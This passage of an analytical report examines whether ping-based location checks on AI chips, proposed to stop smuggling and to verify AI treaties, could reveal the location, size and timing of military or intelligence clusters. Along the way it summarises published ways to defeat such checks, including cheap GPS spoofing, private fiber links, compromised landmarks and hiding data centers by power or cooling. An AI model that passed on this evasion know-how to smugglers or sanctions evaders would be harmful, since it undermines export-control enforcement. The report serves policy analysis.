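# Can AI chip location checks expose military and other sensitive data centers?

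## What is AI chip location verification, and why could it expose sensitive sites?

AI chip location verification is any method an outside party uses to check where an AI chip physically is. This verifier may be a chip maker, a government or, in some proposals, a treaty body. Interest in such checks comes mostly from the United States, where officials want to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. But a check that can find smuggled chips can also locate lawfully bought ones, including those a government runs in a building whose location it wants to hide from other countries.

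### Chips, clusters and export controls

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training or running AI models. It is a different product from the graphics cards in gaming PCs. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) quote in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Operators link these chips into clusters so that thousands can work on one task. O'Gara and colleagues say that a typical leading model relies on more than 100,000 H100s, and that the largest data centers then under construction would hold hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars.

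The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips in 2022. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the aim as keeping a technological edge over China and limiting military uses of AI; O'Gara and colleagues also cite surveillance. Politicians still mainly cite the military concern. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The controls do not ban all sales to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, February 2026) discusses a US decision to let China buy the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip.

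Large-scale smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at the same hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The number of smuggled chips is much less clear. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that such estimates are shaky because they are based on the smuggling that investigators happened to catch.

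Exporters lose track of their chips partly because most AI chips that American firms sell abroad are made outside the United States, which leaves American law enforcement few chances to notice a diversion or step in. The designer also often doesn't sell to the final user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller. There are only a few big distributors, but the resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald described a typical case in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

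The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers and enforces the controls, holds export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped over time, not what is in a given building today. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which chips deserve investigation once they are overseas. Inspections help, but inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already on their way to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

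### Three ways to locate a chip

In 2024, Brass and Aarne sorted the remote methods into three families in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Much of the later work builds on this paper. In "asset-reported" methods, the chip calculates its position from satellite signals such as GPS and sends the result to the verifier. "Topology-based" methods map the network around the chip by identifying which cell towers or wifi routers are in range, or which internet address it uses. "Delay-based" methods time the chip's replies to landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. Many authors call these methods ping-based location verification, because a ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see how long the answer takes.

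GPS is far more precise than timing. It can fix a position to within meters, while timing gives an area at best several kilometers across and often far larger. But satellite signals often fail to get through the walls and metal of a data center, and ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with modest skills can fake them. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost the researchers about $200. Another demonstration faked the network surroundings for under $120, and methods that rely on those surroundings would typically need an antenna on the chip as well. A $200 cost will not deter someone holding an illegal chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

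Timing is harder to cheat because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. Delaying a reply is easy, but that only makes the chip look farther away or spreads its possible location over half the globe, which is itself a warning sign. Making a distant chip look near is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald say it could be done by using private high-speed fiber links, which avoid the delays of the public internet, or by taking over a landmark. Both methods take more money and skill than faking GPS.

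Timing probably also needs no new hardware, because the chips already hold the keys needed to identify them. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared timing with physical visits, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and the other geolocation methods. They judged only timing and physical visits to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then compared the costs of those two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

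Timing became the favored method for its security and cost. It gives only a rough location because of how the internet carries signals, not because anyone wanted to protect a host state's secrets. IAPS sees "clear advantages" in making the location as precise as possible, and mentions only in a footnote that fine resolution may have drawbacks for privacy and data sensitivity.

### One check, from request to result

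Take a chip that, according to its paperwork, is in Malaysia.

In Avellar and Grunewald's version of the check, BIS periodically asks the exporter or the end user to have the chip contact the nearest landmark. The owner has to cooperate because ordinary firewalls block such messages. The chip also has to be switched on and connected. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so the method misses any diversion that happens in transit.

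The next step is attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Without this step, the owner could put any cheap computer near the landmark and have it answer for the chip. An unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS work, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that most AI chips can't run the exchange by themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server has to pass the messages along. The design must therefore keep that processor from copying the chip's key and answering alone from somewhere else.

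The landmark then sends a message, waits for the reply and records the round-trip time. The unsigned proposal has each landmark do this about 20 times and keep the shortest result, because network congestion can only add delay. The verifier uses that time to calculate the farthest the chip could be from the landmark. This distance gives a circle on the map around each landmark, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

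Finally, the verifier compares that area with a chip registry, a database that records each chip's identity, owner and expected location. If the area fits the chip's registered location in Malaysia, the chip passes. If it doesn't, the proposal recommends measuring again over hours or days before anyone is accused, since unusual internet routing can cause a false alarm.

Ping timing narrows a chip's location only to an area, but the registry may contain an address. IAPS leaves open whether an entry would give the chip's location or only its country. Avellar and Grunewald favor registering chips at specific locations because that makes evasion harder. Under their version, the owner of a secret site would disclose its address before the first ping, and the ping would only test whether that address was correct.

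### Catching smugglers and verifying treaties

To enforce export controls against a suspected buyer or middleman, officials need to know whether a chip is outside the countries where it may not go. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Fist described the output to Reuters as a general, country-level location, which would still be far more than BIS has now.

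The other use is to verify an agreement between rival states to limit the training of very powerful models. Each government would want evidence that the other's chips were where it had declared them to be, and that it was not running a large undeclared cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes remote timing checks to support an audited chip registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also includes ping-based tracking among its tools, but describes its precision as relatively low.

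These agreements are still proposals, and verifying them would require more from the technology than catching smugglers does. The suspect would be a state, with intelligence services and perhaps little fear of being found out. IAPS puts difficult treaty cases in its hardest class of adversary. The verifier would also want more information. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location checks to detect large clusters in a region, as a sign that someone is training a big model, but says this would be impractical if the location is vaguer than several kilometers. This is awkward for a host state, because the precision needed to find undeclared clusters would also help a verifier map declared ones. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms for later agreements, so design choices that look harmless when the target is smuggling may well carry over to treaties.

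### A foreign verifier and an intelligence cluster

Suppose a government on decent terms with Washington lawfully buys 10,000 Nvidia chips through a reseller. Its intelligence service links them into one cluster in an unmarked building outside the capital. A few months later, an American verifier asks where the chips are.

If the service answers, the verifier receives replies from 10,000 separately identified chips, all in the same area and with nearly the same delays. These replies reveal the cluster's approximate size and location. The verifier also repeats the checks, and IAPS notes that a lasting change in a chip's delay can indicate that someone has moved it. This helps detect smuggling, but it would also alert the verifier if the service relocated its cluster.

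The service could refuse to report. But IAPS treats chips that never report, or that stop reporting, as suspicious, and the responses it discusses range from an investigation to remotely slowing the chips or shutting them off. IAPS also stresses that its mechanisms would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because the owner makes a claim about the chip and the verifier tests it. That seems right as a description of the technology, but it overstates the owner's freedom, since an owner who refuses to report could lose the use of the chips.

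Many sensitive sites are air-gapped, meaning their computers have no connection to outside networks, so they couldn't use location checks that need one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group campaigning for a US bill that would require location checks, says periodic on-site audits would protect these sites. Such audits wouldn't require a network connection, but an auditor would have to visit the site.

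### Exposing a site and exposing its data

Most of the public argument about location checks has been about data. Critics compare the checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build a back door into encrypted communications. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia has answered that they contain no back doors or "kill switches".

On data the defenders have the better of it, at least for a pure timing check. Such a check handles an identity and an interval of time, and doesn't read the model, the files or the users' questions. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip. (Products can collect more than the bare method requires. Nvidia's own tracking software uses data from the server as well as signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia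 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).)

Burga added that the check would not show exactly where the chip is. That will reassure a commercial cloud company, which often advertises where its data centers are and worries mainly about its customers' files. For an intelligence service, however, the cluster's existence, the number of chips in it and the part of the country it is in may each be classified, and a verifier could learn all three without seeing anything the chips compute.

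## How precisely can signal delays locate a data center?

A timing check may narrow a chip's location to a city or only to a continent. The precision depends mostly on how far away the nearest landmark is and how directly the cables run to it.

### From a delay to a distance

When a landmark sends a message and receives the reply, the signal has covered the distance to the chip at least twice. If the signal can't travel faster than some speed v, the whole trip can't be longer than v times the round-trip time (RTT). The chip's distance d from the landmark is therefore at most half of that:

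d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum but about 200 km per ms in optical fiber. So each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance if the signal stayed in fiber, and 150 km if it might have taken a faster path, such as a radio or laser link.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, fiber speed | Maximum distance, vacuum speed | Area of the fiber-speed circle |
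|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms | 1 km | 1.5 km | 3 square km |
| 0.1 ms | 10 km | 15 km | 314 square km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | 31,400 square km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | 3.1 million square km |

The delay gives only a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. A chip that answers in 10 ms could be 1,000 km away, or right beside the landmark on a slow connection. The delay also doesn't show direction, so the verifier learns only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around the landmark.

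The distance calculated from a delay depends on the assumed signal speed. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which a seller of location technology co-wrote, says it is physically impossible to make a chip look closer to a server than it is. That is strictly true only if the calculation assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. If it assumes the slower speed of light in fiber, someone could in principle make a chip look closer by using a laser or radio link, though IAPS thinks the extra equipment might add too much delay for this to work. But assuming the vacuum speed makes the circle of possible locations around each server about 50% wider. When IAPS tried this on real ping times, it concluded that chips in the right place would often fail to prove it, perhaps in more than half of cases.

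IAPS also worked through an example with real delays between data centers. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is assumed to be in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in central Tokyo, a message takes 4.665 ms one way. Multiplying by 200 km per ms puts the chip at most 933 km from Osaka. China is farther away than that, so the chip passes. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms and the limit grows to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in either Japan or China, so the verifier has a reason to investigate.

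The Tokyo reading is more relevant to a host state because it shows how little a successful check can reveal. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, less than half the calculated maximum of 933 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers about 2.7 million square km, seven times the area of Japan, and includes most of Japan and most of South Korea. Someone with only this reading would learn that the chip was not in China, but almost nothing about which city it was in.

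### Why replies are slow

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, because routes depend on where companies own cable and whose traffic they have agreed to carry. IAPS describes a message sent from Moscow to the IAPS website, on a server about 7,500 km away in New York. The message traveled 11,050 km, passing through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki.

On some routes, the delay is so long that it can't rule out any location on Earth. IAPS puts the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai at about 356 ms, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, though the distance to Bratislava is about nine times as great. In 356 ms, a signal in fiber could travel 35,600 km each way, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

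Signal delays can overstate distance even on short domestic routes. The unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS paper warns that internet providers in less developed networks may route a country's own traffic through points abroad, and that the private networks of some data centers also add delay. *AI Compute Governance*, a blog post that tries the method on public data, calculates a maximum distance of 1,000 km from the 10 ms round trip between Microsoft's two cloud regions in South Korea, far more than the length of the country. The post also reports delays measured from British Columbia. Microsoft's were so long that the circle of possible locations stretched across the Pacific, while Amazon's were several times shorter.

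The chip also takes time to sign its reply. The blog post guesses that this takes less than a millisecond, but a full millisecond would add 100 km to the estimated distance. The post suggests also sending an ordinary ping, which needs no signature, and comparing the two times.

Keeping only the fastest reply corrects for temporary congestion, but not for a detour that slows every message equally. However, the verifier can use results from more than one day. Every genuine reply gives a valid maximum for the chip's distance, so as long as the chip isn't moved, later slow replies don't weaken the limit set by the fastest one. Unless the owner deliberately delays every reply, a host state's exposure depends on the fastest reply its chips give over several years, which may be much faster than a typical one.

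Verifiers can also correct for the usual detours. In the unsigned proposal, landmarks a known distance apart ping one another to measure how far a signal normally travels in a given time. A curve drawn above about 95% of these observations then sets the maximum distance. This makes the circles smaller, but they no longer prove that the chip is inside them, because about one reading in 20 would produce a circle that leaves it out. With ten landmarks and independent errors, there would be a 40% chance that at least one circle was wrong. This is why the proposal recommends a method that still works when some readings are bad.

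Other methods drop the hard limit altogether. O'Gara and colleagues describe several that use past measurements from each landmark to calculate the likeliest location.

Timing data that is too imprecise to support an accusation of smuggling may still help a foreign intelligence service find a cluster. An export official who accuses a company needs a limit that will stand up to challenge, while an intelligence service can start from a best guess, check it by other means and drop it if it is wrong.

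### How several circles narrow the area

In an invented example, two landmarks are 400 km apart and a chip answers each in 2.5 ms. At fiber speed, each reply places the chip inside a circle with a radius of 250 km and an area of about 196,000 square km, a little less than Great Britain. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 100 km wide and 300 km long that covers about 20,400 square km, roughly the size of Wales.

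If a third landmark lies 350 km from the middle of the lens along its long axis, and the chip also responds to this one in 2.5 ms, the third circle overlaps only one tip of the lens. That tip covers about 1,550 square km, roughly the size of Greater London.

This example overstates the method's precision because it assumes that the signals followed a nearly straight line. If detours made the replies 50% slower, each circle would have a radius of 375 km, and the first two would overlap by about 157,000 square km instead of 20,400. A cautious verifier who used the speed of light in a vacuum would get the same result from the original replies. Small changes in the radius greatly change the overlap because it is only the thin strip where two large circles meet.

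The landmarks also need to be on different sides of the chip. If the first two were only 50 km apart, their 250 km circles would share about 171,000 square km, so the second landmark would add little. An extra landmark can never enlarge the overlap, but a distant one often leaves it unchanged because its circle is big enough to contain all of it.

The chip may not be near the middle of the area that signal delays leave possible. In every paper IAPS surveyed that used internet landmarks, the real location was closer to an edge.

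### What researchers have measured

According to IAPS, timing methods can locate a machine to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. It adds that recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km where the landmarks are very well distributed. A verifier still can't count on 10 km for any given chip, because half of the errors in such a test are larger than the median.

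Studies with broader coverage tend to report accuracy of about 100 km. The unsigned proposal cites one that achieved this in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. It also cites Sheng and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which used 450 landmarks in the United States and located machines to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. A circle with that radius is about the size of Belgium.

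Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the US bill that would require location checks, quote similar numbers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (nearly 100 km), which may well come from the same research. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles and describes the check as verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. If that figure is a median, the description overstates what the check can verify, because many chips inside the radius would appear to be outside it.

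Tests on AI chips are rarer. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed chips rented from cloud companies, and their results show how much the landmarks matter. They first timed a machine, supposedly in Sofia, against 48 public servers, 30 of which gave usable times. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

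To locate a B200, a recent Nvidia data center chip, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published coordinates. Of the 169 devices that returned a time, one recorded a reply in under a millisecond, although its listed location was much too far away for that. The listed location was probably wrong, so they discarded the reading. Using the other 168, they placed the chip within 44 km of the data center that the cloud company had named. The nearest device had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, so the chip could be at most 79 km from it.

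Alpay and Alpay also tested a V100, an older Nvidia chip, with 167 devices. The measurements placed the chip only within 270 km of its declared site, and the nearest device's circle had a radius of 298 km. The B200 test used almost the same number of devices but was about six times as precise. They attribute the difference to landmark density, because the B200 had a device nearby and the V100 did not.

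This was a small test on commercial machines that nobody was trying to hide. But Alpay and Alpay had no access to the chips' built-in keys and couldn't choose where the measuring devices were. A verifier with its own devices in well-chosen places should be able to do at least as well. Alpay and Alpay describe their method's precision as metropolitan to continental, and say it can't identify a rack.

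The tests on Nvidia's H100 are less informative about distance. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of data center security experts demonstrated ping-based location on the chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary and give no error figure for it. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), Nvidia has also built a tool that can indicate which country a chip is in, and a company official said its accuracy was on a par with other internet-based services. Accuracy at that level could mean identifying a chip's city or only its country.

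None of these tests involved a military or intelligence site. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how accurate verifiers could be in different regions, especially in and around countries under export controls. The results from Europe and the United States probably don't apply to places with fewer landmarks and worse cables.

### Which landmark layouts reveal a country, a city or a site

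IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks at most would probably be enough to enforce export controls worldwide. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only several each, because they are far from countries like China and Russia. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each landmark would cover one large city or subregion. Landmarks must be closer together near forbidden countries because a check can clear a chip only if the circle around the landmark, calculated with the distance formula, stops short of the nearest forbidden country. In such a network, many chips would be hundreds of kilometers from the nearest landmark, and a check would reveal little more than the country or part of the continent they are in.

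A chip in a city with its own landmark is much easier to locate. Avellar and Grunewald recommend putting landmarks in or near major data center hubs and building dense networks near areas with a high smuggling risk. The unsigned proposal calls for especially dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea. A nearby landmark with good cable connections could get replies in under a millisecond, as the device near the B200 did, which would place a chip within a metropolitan region.

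Taiwan and South Korea have strong reasons to hide military computing from their neighbors, but they could end up with some of the most precise location checks in the world because of where smugglers are likely to operate. China would be harder to map because, according to the unsigned proposal, its national firewall and network structure would probably cause longer delays and strange routes. The proposal doesn't treat this as a problem, since the aim is to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries. Any exposure would therefore mainly affect states that buy chips legally.

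Timing may not be enough for data centers right next to a border. For these sites, the unsigned proposal suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the verifier would then get a nearly exact position. The host state would lose whatever protection timing's imprecision had given it.

Remote sites are harder to locate precisely because the calculated maximum distance can never be smaller than the true distance. If a cluster is on a base 400 km from the nearest landmark, the resulting circle will always have a radius of at least 400 km. The verifier would need landmarks on several sides, with fairly direct cables, to narrow the location down much further.

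Cost is unlikely to keep the network sparse. IAPS tentatively estimates that a landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, running 450 landmarks, the number used for the 100 km result in the United States, would cost at most about $3 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald budget $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, which could cover that many.

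IAPS recommends placing large numbers of landmarks close to areas of interest because they make it harder to fake a location. It adds that they would also make the results more precise, "perhaps even at the data center level". A verifier who only wanted to stop cheating could therefore end up with much more precise locations.

IAPS doesn't say how close the landmarks would have to be for this, but we can get a rough idea from the formula. The reply has to arrive within a hundredth of a millisecond to show that a chip is within 1 km of a landmark. Signing the reply and passing it through the server's processor and the network switches could easily take longer than that, so a landmark across town probably couldn't locate a chip that precisely over the ordinary internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that precision could be very high if the landmark is very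 close to the chip.

The closest landmark would be one inside the data center. Bill Foster, a US congressman, proposes something similar in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. His "trusted sentinel module" is an electronic device in a known location that exchanges signed messages with the chips around it. Foster describes a data center in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. An on-site module would detect within moments that the chips had stopped responding.

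At that range, however, timing does not help anyone find a site, because the verifier already learned the address when the module was installed. The fast replies only confirm that the chips are still there. A host state with a secret cluster would reveal its location by agreeing to the installation.

Timing alone wouldn't pick out the building that houses a secret cluster in a capital with several landmarks. The verifier may have installed the landmarks to watch commercial data centers, without knowing that the cluster's building exists. If the cluster uses the same fast connections, it might answer one landmark in 0.2 ms, which would place it within 20 km of that landmark. That leaves about 1,250 square km of city and suburbs where it could be.

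## What would location reports add to what satellites and spies already show?

A verifier would receive replies from every chip in the scheme, month after month, and could compare them with the chip registry. Together, the replies and the registry could show how many chips share a site, what type they are, who bought them and when they arrived. A rival can already learn some of this from satellite images, sales records and spies, so location checks expose a site only insofar as they reveal more.

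### What many reports show together

A verifier can tell which chips share a site more easily than it can find the site. In an invented example, 2,000 chips answer three landmarks in 3.2, 7.9 and 11.4 ms, and another 2,000 answer the same landmarks in 3.2, 8.6 and 10.1 ms. Because internet traffic takes detours, those delays may leave a huge area where either group could be. But the verifier can tell that there are probably two sites, because chips behind the same internet connection share the same detours and so should have similar delays.

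Grouping can still produce errors. Two buildings in one town may look like one site because they share a connection, or one hall may look like two sites because its operator splits it between two internet providers. Alpay and Alpay timed chips one at a time, so their tests don't show how well grouping would work in practice. If it does work, a verifier that knows one chip's address, perhaps from an old inspection, would have a good idea where the other 1,999 chips in its group are.

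Replies can also help date changes at a data center. If 2,000 chips reply for the first time in the same week, someone has probably just switched on a new cluster. If they stop replying for ten days and then resume with different delays, someone has probably moved them. A change in delay without a gap is weaker evidence of a move because, as IAPS notes, new network links can also change delays.

The verifier would learn much less about what the chips are doing. IAPS suggests that someone who finds a large cluster could roughly estimate the size of the model being trained on it. That estimate would be an upper limit at best, because a timing check doesn't show whether the chips are working together, or working at all.

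Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that even narrow compliance reports, combined with evidence such as power use, satellite images, hiring and supply-chain movements, might reveal a laboratory's development schedule or how quickly a state could mobilize its computing. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future tools. The paper does not measure how much could be inferred. Daley also warns that a monitor could learn which facilities support national-security work, but this warning is about a treaty monitor who might ask about chip use and network traffic as well as location.

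### What silence shows

Chips in an air-gapped cluster can't answer location checks, but sales records may still show who bought them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. It would let each country's own authorities compare complete sales records with declared clusters, while international inspectors could check small samples. A verifier with a full chip registry and regular location checks could go beyond samples and list every chip that never responds.

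Most failures to respond to a location check will have ordinary causes. If faults and maintenance keep 2% of chips from responding to any given check, about 80 chips in an order of 4,000 should fail to respond. If all 4,000 fail to respond, there is almost certainly a common cause. The chips might be in a warehouse, behind a firewall that nobody has configured to allow the checks, in the hands of smugglers or on an air-gapped network.

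The warehouse explanation becomes less plausible after a year, and the buyer's identity helps distinguish between the others. A trading company registered three months before the sale suggests smuggling, while a defense ministry's usual contractor suggests an air-gapped site. In the second case, the verifier would know the type of chip in a secret cluster, the approximate purchase date and the most chips the cluster could have received from that order. It would not know where the chips were unless the registry held an address. With no delays to compare, it also couldn't tell whether the 4,000 chips were in one building or spread over 40.

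The exporting government may already have most of this information from the sale. But if a ministry buys 10,000 chips for both office work and intelligence work, the sales record doesn't show how it divided them. A location check might reveal the split if the office chips respond and the intelligence chips don't. All of this is inferred from how a registry and a location check would work together.

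### What outsiders can already see

Rivals can find big data centers without location reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that large ones are visible from the air and give off distinctive heat. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and the power lines that feed thousands of these chips are easy to see in satellite images.

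Commercial satellite images can already be used to estimate how much power a data center's computers could use and to look for signs that it is running. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one zone of nearly identical buildings because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Their estimate for the four finished buildings that remained was 286 megawatts (MW) in total. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" around fans, a sign that the fans were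 turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the buildings were running.

They couldn't count the chips from above, so they worked from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They assumed that chips were installed four months after sale and that the buildings were filled with whatever Huawei had been selling at the time. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A location check that identified each chip would replace that range with a count, although an American scheme for Nvidia's chips wouldn't cover Huawei's.

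Paper records also help locate data centers. When a search of published images fails, Epoch AI's researchers search text sources and often find a more precise address in a document such as a permit application, according to its *Methodology*. By August 2026, Epoch AI's public directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

These methods have been better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but had identified the facilities that held only 15%. The 15% figure is probably out of date, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave the same share when the database tracked just 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch AI also looked only for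 large facilities. Still, millions of chips seem to have a publicly known owner but no publicly known building, and a location check would help fill that gap.

### Small and hidden sites

Satellites are much worse at detecting data centers below about 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to roughly 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW data center needs tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

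The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from Joshua Clymer's test of a data center classifier he built. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing which image to look at. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its searches may miss obscure sites and says the many smaller ones are under 100 MW.

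Electricity records don't reliably identify data centers. A data center's demand is unusually steady day and night, but so is the demand of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and concludes that a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. It also notes that around 500 existing data centers have more than 10 MW, and that a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

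In an early paper on treaty verification, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful about heat. They called infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of AI chips is difficult to mask. But they also listed ways around it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. A state could hide its power use by putting the data center inside a power plant, and its purchases by using shell companies.

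A data center may be easier to detect during construction than after it is finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites and supply-chain checks together could probably track an underwater data center during construction, but that finding a finished one would be much harder. A military that installs servers in an existing building on an existing base may do very little construction that others could notice.

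In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six main layers of verification. They treat satellite images, supplier information and open sources only as supplements to these layers, because a determined state could get around them. One of the six layers is national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted signals and hacking. These methods may work without the other state's cooperation, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Hiding a site can also create new leads. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so a state that hired one would have to trust the company's staff to keep quiet.

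A rival's spies may therefore have found some hidden clusters already. Public sources can't show how many, and this is the biggest uncertainty in judging what location reports would add. A report might add nothing about a cluster the rival knows well, but it could let the rival check a rumor from a single human source about a cluster it only suspects.

### Three sites compared

The sites in this table are invented, and the entries are judgments about what location reports would add to images, records and public statements. The two rows for the military base differ only in whether the chips can respond to a location check.

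| Site | Address | Purpose | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt commercial campus | Nothing | Little or nothing | A count instead of an estimate |
| 4,000 chips on a military base, connected | Possibly, with other evidence | Probably, if the base becomes known | A close estimate |
| 4,000 chips on a military base, air-gapped | Only if the registry holds it | A hint from the buyer | An upper limit |
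| Government work rented in a commercial data center | Nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing about the government's share |

#### A gigawatt commercial campus

Owners of very large sites tend to advertise them. In August 2026, the Chinese company Envision opened a campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The same week, the state newspaper Global Times published the location, a photograph and the planned capacity of 2 gigawatts in *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Foreign analysts went inside on a tour in September, which they described in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026).

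The visit is a good reason not to rely on publicity for the campus's capacity. Global Times had reported that the campus was complete and operating, but Tan and colleagues reported that the builders had delivered only a first phase of 120 MW and that the rest was still under construction. They gave the planned capacity as 800 MW for the computers, which may measure something different from Envision's figure of 2 GW.

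Satellite images can show when a hall is finished and sometimes whether its fans are turning, but not how many racks are full. On a campus like this, location reports would let a verifier count the chips as the halls fill. That could matter to a rival trying to estimate a country's total computing power, but it wouldn't expose a secret site.

#### A few thousand chips on a military base

At the estimated 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, a cluster of 4,000 would need just under 5 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. The base is probably on public maps, but a rival doesn't know that one of its buildings contains an AI cluster.

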